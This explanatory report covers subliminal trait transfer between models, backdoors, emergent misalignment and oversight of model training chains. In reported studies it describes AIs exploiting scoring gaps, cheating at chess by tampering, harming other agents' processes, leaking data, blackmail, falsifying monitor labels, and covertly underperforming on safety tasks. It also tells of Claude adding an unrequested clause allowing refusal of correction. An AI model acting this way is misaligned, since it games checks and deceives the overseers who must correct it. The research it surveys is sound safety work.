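Low rates of visible cheating are only partly reassuring. In December 2026, the testing company Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring in 0.8% of cases, compared with 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The gap shows that developers can greatly reduce cheating, but the test can't distinguish a model that does the work because users want it done from one that does it because it expects a grader to catch cheating.

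Developers can also watch for problems during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking automatic warnings of misbehaviour throughout each reinforcement learning run, partly to decide whether to continue or change the run. These warnings are most informative when they do not affect the reward. If the developer penalises whatever triggers them, the warning system becomes another grader that the model is trained to satisfy.

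## Can a model pass on traits that nobody can see in its data?

When a student model learns to score well with a biased judge, a careful reader could find the bias in the student's answers. In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the first case of subliminal learning, where a student picks up a trait from data in which a reader would find no sign of it. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

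### Owls in lists of numbers

The experiment starts with a system prompt, a standing instruction that a language model receives before the user's first question. The prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The researchers ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers. For example, it might continue a list beginning 693, 738, 556 with 347 and 982. A program removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls. Finally, the researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

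With GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same ones 12% of the time, so training on number lists alone does not explain the result. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of number lists. When the teacher was misaligned, meaning that it tended to give harmful answers, its student gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the data.

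Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers among the answers, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their order. This sharply reduced the transfer, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) recount in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. For GPT-4.1 nano, the model in that test, the signal therefore lay mostly in the order of the numbers.

Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain the effect as many weak correlations that add up. Suppose a typical list is 1% more probable when the owl prompt is present than when it is absent. A single list is then very weak evidence of which model wrote it, but over 10,000 lists the advantages multiply to 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Someone who could compute both sets of probabilities would have no doubt about the source, while a person reading the lists would still see only numbers. Fine-tuning adds up small updates from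 all the lists, so it can pick up the total. Syla and Li stress that this isn't literally cryptography, since the teacher does not encrypt a message and the student does not decode one.

### What one training step guarantees

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about two models that start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small training step towards some trait, which changes its weights by δ. The student then takes one small step to copy the teacher's outputs on an unrelated input, such as a list of numbers. For small changes, the teacher's outputs on that input differ from the student's by Jδ, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. If the student reduces the squared difference, its weights change by:

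Δ = ηJᵀJδ

Here η sets the size of the student's step. The overlap between the two changes is:

δ · Δ = η‖Jδ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. The two steps have zero overlap only if the teacher's step left the teacher's outputs on that input unchanged. Otherwise, because the teacher's step followed the slope of its own training loss, the student's step lowers that loss too, even though the student never trains on the teacher's task.

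A model with two weights can show how a trait passes through unrelated data. Suppose its tendency to name owls is w₁ + 2w₂, and its score for a particular number is 3w₁ − 4w₂. A training step that favours owls moves the weights by (0.1, 0.2), which changes the number's score by 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. A student with the same formulas then trains to match the lower score with a step size of 0.1, so its weights move by 0.1 × (−0.5) × (3, −4) = (−0.15, 0.2). Its owl tendency rises by −0.15 + 0.4 = 0.25, although it trained only on the number. If the student were a different model, with the same formula for the number but an owl tendency of 2w₁ + w₂, the same step would lower its owl tendency by 0.1.

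The theorem doesn't fully cover the owl experiment, where the teacher's preference came from a system prompt and its weights never changed. Real training also takes thousands of steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local statement, valid near the shared starting point, with no guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far away. A non-negative overlap can also be too small to matter.

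*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studies subliminal learning over many training steps in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher trained on digits using only the digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing.

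The student's updates overlapped with the direction that improves digit recognition in 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated). When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still copied the extra outputs as well as before. In this network, the student's digit recognition therefore depended on the weak overlap.

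Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of network in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*. They found that more of the skill passes to the student when there are more extra outputs, and that random noise transfers the skill better than structured images because it exercises more of the network. Here too, varied inputs help a student learn, including things nobody meant to teach.

### What the student picks up from the numbers

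The theorem leaves open how a teacher's preference for owls affects the numbers it writes. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* proposes that certain tokens are entangled, meaning that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of other, unrelated ones. This happens because a language model chooses among far more tokens than its internal state has dimensions. If "owl" and "087" are entangled, a teacher that favours owls writes 087 slightly more often, and a student that learns to write 087 more often also becomes more likely to name owls.

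Bau Lab tested this without any training, by telling a Qwen model in the system prompt that it loves a particular number. The prompt raised the model's preference for the matching animal in 12 of 18 cases, while subliminal learning had worked in 7 of the 18. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins and failed for bulls, dogs and lions.

Entanglement can't fully explain the effect, however. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Simon Schrodi and colleagues found the effect persists when the student trains only on tokens that are not entangled with the animal. Schrodi's group points instead to divergence tokens, the rare places in a list where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. An owl teacher and a cat teacher might write the same numbers almost everywhere but differ at one place, where the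 owl teacher writes 412 and the cat teacher writes 587. Leaving these tokens out of the student's training mostly removes the transfer, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns a single direction inside the network from such tokens. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model's behaviour one way. Blank and colleagues computed such a vector by subtracting a model's average activations under a neutral prompt from those under a prompt about cats, for example. When they removed this direction from the teacher but kept the prompt, almost none of the trait passed to the student. When they gave the teacher the vector without the prompt, the student still acquired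 the trait. Fine-tuning gave the student a similar direction, and resetting that direction removed more than half of the trait.

Unlike the others, this account predicts that subliminal learning should fail for an animal if adding that animal's vector does not change a model's favourite animal. In a test of 16 animals, the vector had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and none of the four transferred. The account would also explain why the effect is weaker between different models. A vector for owls has a similar meaning in any model, but its side effects on numbers are accidental and specific to one model's weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) supports this by showing that adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student made the transfer substantially stronger, presumably because the noise created more accidental side effects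 for the two models to share.

The explanation for how traits transfer may differ between models. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher used each number, then built lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists preserved 40–92% of the transfer in small Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models. With Pythia, someone comparing the teacher's number counts with those of an unbiased model could have seen that something had changed.

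### Is it an artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, raise the most serious objection. Most of these experiments use LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which makes fine-tuning cheap by leaving the original weights W₀ fixed and learning a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow tables of numbers, and α sets the size of the correction. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have. A 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights has 16 million entries, but at rank 8, B and A together have only 64,000.

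Nief and colleagues trained students at many ranks and found that the effect was weak at very low ranks, strongest in the middle and weak again at high ranks. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. When the teacher loved wolves, the student mentioned them in 1% of its answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

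The system prompt mattered as much as the rank. In training and in testing, the student had either Qwen's standard prompt, a version that calls it ChatGPT, or no prompt. The table gives the highest share of wolf answers across ranks from 2 to 256.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | None | 13.1% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% |
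| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0% |
| None | None | 19.9% |

The 13.1% probably has little to do with the teacher, because students trained with the ChatGPT prompt and tested without a prompt scored about the same. Nief and colleagues traced this dependence on the prompt to individual words. Most of the effect returned when they switched on the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, and very little returned when they switched it on everywhere else. The student seems to have attached the preference to something present in every training example.

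They also varied the temperature at which the teacher wrote its numbers. A preference for cats transferred best at temperature zero, where the teacher always writes its most probable token, while a preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures. They suggest this is because a teacher that is very confident in an unusual number writes it every time at temperature zero, while a teacher that spreads its probability over several numbers shows that spread only when it samples from them. At a very high temperature the signal disappears, but the data also loses most of its value. A developer therefore can't count on raising or lowering the temperature to keep a trait out.

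Later evidence weakens the claim that LoRA causes the transfer. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer under full fine-tuning in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, using the simplest training algorithm and a high learning rate. Blank and colleagues had reported that this algorithm does not work, and they also saw the trait pass only under low-rank training. Nief and colleagues list a single learning rate and 10,000 examples as their standard settings, which may not have suited full fine-tuning. Their findings about the prompt hold up better but are only partly reassuring. A company normally gives its product one standard prompt, so a student trained under that prompt could show customers a trait that would not appear in tests under another prompt.

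### Skills, backdoors and cheating

Most tests for a favourite animal count how often the student names it. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes acquire a trait similar but not identical to the teacher's. Nief and colleagues likewise found that students of wolf-loving teachers named the wolverine, an answer that a search for the exact word may misclassify. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that such tests cannot distinguish a liking for owls from a general tendency to mention them.

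Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried harder cases. In the first, they trained a teacher to reproduce the outputs of a tiny neural network with random weights, a skill that no model could have met before. The teacher then wrote lists of words and answers to everyday requests, with all digits removed. A student learned part of the skill when it was trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position in these texts. It explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a straight-line formula fitted to the real data. When trained on the written text alone, the student learned only the right answer format.

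In the second case, the teacher had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. It answered in French if the question contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students trained on its number lists answered in French on 23.5% of questions with a woman's name and on none of the others. The backdoor also passed to students trained on the written numbers without the probabilities, but this took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the effect was weaker, peaking at 17%.

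The third teacher cheated at chess against an engine so strong that the only way to win was to tamper with the game, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained only on this teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers without the habit cheated in at most 7.3%.

These results fit the single-direction account less well. Dubiński and colleagues fitted the best steering vector they could find for the random network. It matched the student on familiar inputs but did much worse on inputs halfway between training inputs. All the students performed worse than their teachers. The researchers describe the work as proof that such transfer can happen, but it doesn't establish how often it would in practice.

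### Bad data that look bad

Subliminal learning, in which the training data look harmless, is easy to confuse with emergent misalignment, in which visibly bad data on a narrow subject cause misbehaviour on many others. In the best-known example of emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tuned a model only on code with security flaws, and it began to endorse rule by AI and extremist politics when asked about unrelated subjects. Anyone who inspected the data could have found the flaws, but the surprise was how far their effect spread.

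The two can occur one after the other, as Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) show in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They used narrow bad data, such as harmful medical advice, to make teacher models misaligned. Each teacher then used harmless prompts to train a student that started from the same well-behaved model. For ordinary fine-tuning, another model first removed any harmful or incoherent answers from the teacher's output. The table gives results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, as the share of a student's answers that were harmful but coherent. The teachers averaged 83.3% and the original model 6.7%.

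| How the student learned | Everyday requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on the teacher's answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The last row is the most surprising because its student never trained on text the teacher wrote. The teacher only supplied the probability of each token the student chose. In tests on another model, removing the student's harmful attempts before each update made no difference.

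Much less of the trait passed through mathematics problems than through everyday requests, even though there were about six times as many mathematics problems. Advice on health or money can be slightly worse in ways that no filter catches, so part of the transfer through everyday requests may have been visible in the data. Still, harmful answers were about four times as common after training on mathematics as before.

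Askin and colleagues separated the teacher's influence from the data's by pairing one misaligned teacher with text that a different misaligned model had written. The student's pattern of misbehaviour followed the teacher's, while the data mainly affected how much of that pattern the student picked up. In both emergent and subliminal misalignment, changing the subject weakened the effect less than changing the task. A model that learned to give bad medical tutoring was likely to give bad financial tutoring too, but less likely to write bad summaries.

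### From one model family to another

Cloud and colleagues found transfer mainly between copies of the same model, as the theorem would suggest. Others have confirmed this for narrow data. In Dubiński and colleagues' work, a Qwen student's accuracy at counting letters in a phrase rose from 27.3% to as much as 59.8% after it trained on unrelated answers from a Qwen teacher that was good at the task. A student from NVIDIA's Nemotron family scored 9.8% before similar training and 9.5% after, though it could learn the task directly.

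Tang and colleagues used a very large number of runs to look for weaker effects. They trained students on number lists from teachers whose starting weights, training data, size or design differed from the students' own. The table shows how often a student was more likely to name the teacher's animal than every comparison student was, and the typical gain in probability in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison | Typical gain in those runs |
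|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every row is well above chance, so shared starting weights are not necessary. But the typical gain between unrelated models is small, and in the Pythia models the strongest cases came after long training that also damaged the student's general use of language.

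With on-policy distillation, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, sometimes more strongly than from a teacher built on the student's own base. This is partly because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for all tokens, including "bear", even when the text never contains the word. When the researchers left animal names out of the comparison, transfer dropped sharply, and between Pythia models of two sizes it almost vanished.

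Richer text carries traits between model families more readily than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, that normal-looking text can pass on positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City, Stalin and Ronald Reagan. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) concludes that the effect is most consistent within one model but can cross to others when the prompts cover many subjects. Such text may contain cues that any model would read the same way, such as slightly warmer wording.

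### Agent transcripts with the harm removed

Developers increasingly train agents on transcripts written by another model, so it matters whether removing the harmful steps makes such data safe. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested this by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on transcripts written by Google's Gemini. The first set included transcripts in which the agent shut down another agent's process, or lowered its priority to free computing power for itself. The second was a copy of the first from which Gemini had removed every harmful action. Gemini wrote the third set to be harmless from the start. Each set held about 1,000 transcripts.

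After training, Dixit ran each model 1,000 times through a scenario in which an agent can leak confidential information.

| Training data | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| A public collection of tool-use examples | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
| Harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
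| Harmful actions left in | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Something in the remaining steps still affected the student, perhaps their order or the choice of tools, but Dixit could not tell which. Of the 20 points that the filtered data added, about 11 also appeared with transcripts that Gemini had written to be harmless. Only the other 9 are linked to the harmful instructions behind the original data.

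The study is also limited because it used one student model and one prompt for each scenario, and its transcripts left out the written reasoning that real agents usually produce. The models trained on the harmful or filtered data also attempted blackmail in 1.7% and 2.6% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the original model, but none of the trained models showed any scheming or faking of good behaviour in other tests. The effect therefore seems narrow, but it means a developer cannot assume that data is clean just because the visible harm is gone.

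### How large is the risk?

Subliminal learning needs a teacher with an unwanted trait, and the student usually picks up a weaker version of it. The risk is greatest when a developer distils one of its own models into another that started from the same weights, especially if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. The risk is much smaller when a student learns from text on narrow subjects written by another company's model, although the agent transcripts show that traits can still pass between model families.

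None of these experiments trained a model on a full-scale production dataset. Dubiński and colleagues note that production data are larger and more varied than theirs and may overlap with the trait, which could strengthen the transfer, but they did not test this. Askin and colleagues cite one case from production training in which a model had learned to cheat. Filtering out the episodes of cheating did not remove the misalignment that followed.

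The same process can also spread good behaviour. When Askin and colleagues gave misaligned students a well-behaved teacher, all three training methods brought the students back close to the original model, even though the training data had no particular connection to safety. A developer with a trustworthy teacher can therefore benefit from the effect.

In most of these experiments the trait was hidden in the data but easy to find in the student by asking for its favourite animal. A backdoor is harder to find. If the trigger appears in one question in 10,000 and the student responds to it 23.5% of the time, a tester who asks 10,000 random questions has about a 21% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

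## How can developers check what models teach their successors?

A developer who misses a backdoor in a student may later use that student as a teacher. Models increasingly form chains in which each one writes data, sets tasks or grades answers for the next. A chain is harder to check than a single model, partly because a flaw can enter at any generation. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of picking up a new flaw that gets past the developer's checks, and that later models inherit any such flaw. The chance that the sixth model has at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%.

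Small changes can also add up unnoticed. If a developer compares each model only with the one before it, and investigates only when the share of harmful answers rises by more than 2 percentage points, a rise of 1.5 points per generation never triggers an investigation. After six generations, the total rise is 9 points. Comparing every model with the same early model would reveal this increase.

To find the source of a flaw, developers have to go back through the training data of every earlier generation, and some of that data may belong to other companies. If EngGPT2 showed an unexpected behavior, for example, its developers might have to ask NVIDIA, which supplied its instruction data, and the makers of the Qwen and DeepSeek models that generated that data.

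### When the checker is related to the model

People read only a tiny share of what models produce for each other, so other models do most of the checking. The checker is often an earlier version of the model it checks, or a student of the same teacher, so it may have the same flaw and treat the flawed behaviour as normal. Similarly, judges from one model family tend to share errors.

A checker can also do poor work for other reasons. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated high-stakes cases with leading models working as autonomous agents, including one in which a model falsified labels meant for AI monitoring.

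thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI report that found a less obvious problem in the model. On matched programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra met about 16% of the hidden grading criteria when the task looked like ordinary capabilities work and about 10% when it looked like safety research. OpenAI's monitors did not flag this behaviour as misalignment. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams of OpenAI sees no evidence of a strategy and suggests that the model finds such tasks suspicious but does not want to refuse openly. A developer who used this model to write its successor's tests might get weaker tests without knowing it.

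### Records of where data came from

A provenance record lists which model wrote each training example, when, and from what instructions and source. It can't show whether an example is harmful, but if a teacher turns out to have a backdoor, the developer can use the record to find everything that teacher wrote and every student that trained on it. The record also shows which teachers and students started from the same weights. Hidden traits pass most easily between such models.

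Developers can also compare dates to see whether a model's pretraining data could have described a test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the test scenarios, so their pretraining data could not have described the test.

Developers need detailed records of which models wrote their training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) names the six models that wrote its 14.9 million synthetic documents. To remove one model's contribution, a developer would also need to know which documents that model wrote.

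The instructions for writing the data belong in the record too. *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (Lundqvist, 2026) includes an anecdote about using Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents that would teach a model to accept correction, even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested clause saying that a model may decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent. The training then failed on this point, though it worked for other beliefs. When Lundqvist pressed for an explanation, Claude gave the date it had added the clause, but the notes contained no reason for it. A person could have caught the problem more easily by reading the instructions beforehand than by reading thousands of finished documents.

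### Screening the data

Screening removes examples with visible faults, such as insecure code, dangerous medical advice or transcripts in which an agent cheats. It takes little enough compute to run on every example, and it stops many faults before they reach the student. But it can't remove a trait that leaves no visible sign in the text. In research at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found that screening training data is not sufficient on its own (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, October 2026).

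### Testing the student

Testing the finished student can catch a flaw whether it came from the data, the grades or a teacher's probabilities, but only if the tester's questions bring it out. For the rarely triggered backdoor described earlier, asking 100,000 random questions instead of 10,000 would raise the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once from 21% to about 90%. The tester would still expect only two or three strange answers among the 100,000, and would have to recognise them as strange.

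Reading a model's written reasoning may help developers check newer models less than it helped with older ones, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is therefore working on monitors that examine a model's activations directly.

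A test also becomes less useful when the developer trains on similar cases. Kutasov and colleagues showed this with three fictional scenarios in which Claude, acting as an agent, could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs on average. They had Claude write thousands of similar dilemmas, kept only the responses in which the AI behaved well, and trained the model on them. In another approach, the user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice.

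| Training data | Size | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on advice worked as well as training on similar dilemmas and used a 28th of the data, even though the student never practised acting as an agent. In separate audits, which use situations unlike the training data, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never chose blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude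 Opus 4.5.

If Anthropic had looked only at the blackmail scenario, it might have thought the problem was solved. Audits can reveal this kind of failure only if the developer keeps them out of the training data, so each generation of models needs some new audits.

A related checker failed in the same experiments. When the researchers used Anthropic's model for predicting human preferences to choose the training responses, the results were even worse than the 15% in the table. They believe this model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging how an AI should act in such a situation.

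### Can models teach good conduct?

Claude Sonnet 4 produced the advice data. It wrote the dilemmas, answered them and then rewrote its answers to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the model trained on the data still made harmful choices in 19% of runs. So a model can improve on its own conduct by working from written principles that people chose, but the result depends heavily on the quality of the answers.

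Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Together, these reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which in this experiment used tasks that reward harmless behaviour.

Tice and colleagues had tested a similar idea in January 2026 by adding documents during pretraining. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. In some runs, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic articles, stories and lectures about AIs that made either good or bad choices. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action when given two options. The articles and stories covered the scenarios in the first set of questions but not those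 in the second.

| Pretraining text | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, and the advantage remained after further training in conversation and safety. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points.

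But these are multiple-choice questions, and choosing the right option is easier than behaving well over a long task. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a follow-up that used the same kind of documents and a model about the size of o4-mini. After pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on 230,000 about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither set. All three copies then learned mathematics, programming and reasoning by reinforcement learning, without safety training.

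The three copies still differed in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions, though by less than in the original study. In most conversation tests, the two copies with extra documents scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On one test, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better. Averaged over the tests of agents, the three did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may help by making alignment more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behave.

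Anthropic and OpenAI used different documents and different later training, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Anthropic's documents explained principles and reasons, and its later training rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's documents described AIs choosing between two actions, and its later training rewarded only correct answers. Good conduct may therefore need reinforcement after a model first learns it. Neither company has shown that good conduct would last through very long training for ability alone.

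Lindsey was also cautious in December 2026, judging that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so these methods had not removed the general problem.

Models are also beginning to design such training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose methods and data to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods greatly reduced the failures they targeted, including on tests outside the training. Anthropic cautions that automated audits are only a substitute for real situations, and that nobody tested whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning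 on other tasks.

### Outside review and what companies have promised

An outside reviewer is less likely to share the developer's blind spots, especially if it uses its own tests and models. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse (Bowman, Srivastava et al., *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, 2025). However, a model can write training data for its successor before its own release, so tests of public models may find a problem only after the model has passed it on.

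In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei's proposals would also require companies to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally.

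On 30 November 2026, Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the abilities of future models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait gives the company time to test a model before it helps build the next one.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that work on alignment, security and safety is exempt from the wait. Models write some of the data used to teach their successors how to behave, so a new model could apparently start writing that data during the wait. Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic decides which work is exempt and that nobody outside the company can verify the dates. Embedded evaluators could check both the exemptions and the dates if they have access to the relevant records.

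A White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers more companies. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, developers promised to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board are to check that the monitoring works. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

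On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord sets no common testing method, so one auditor might examine the teacher models and the data they wrote while another tests only the finished model. Both could report that a company's controls are working.
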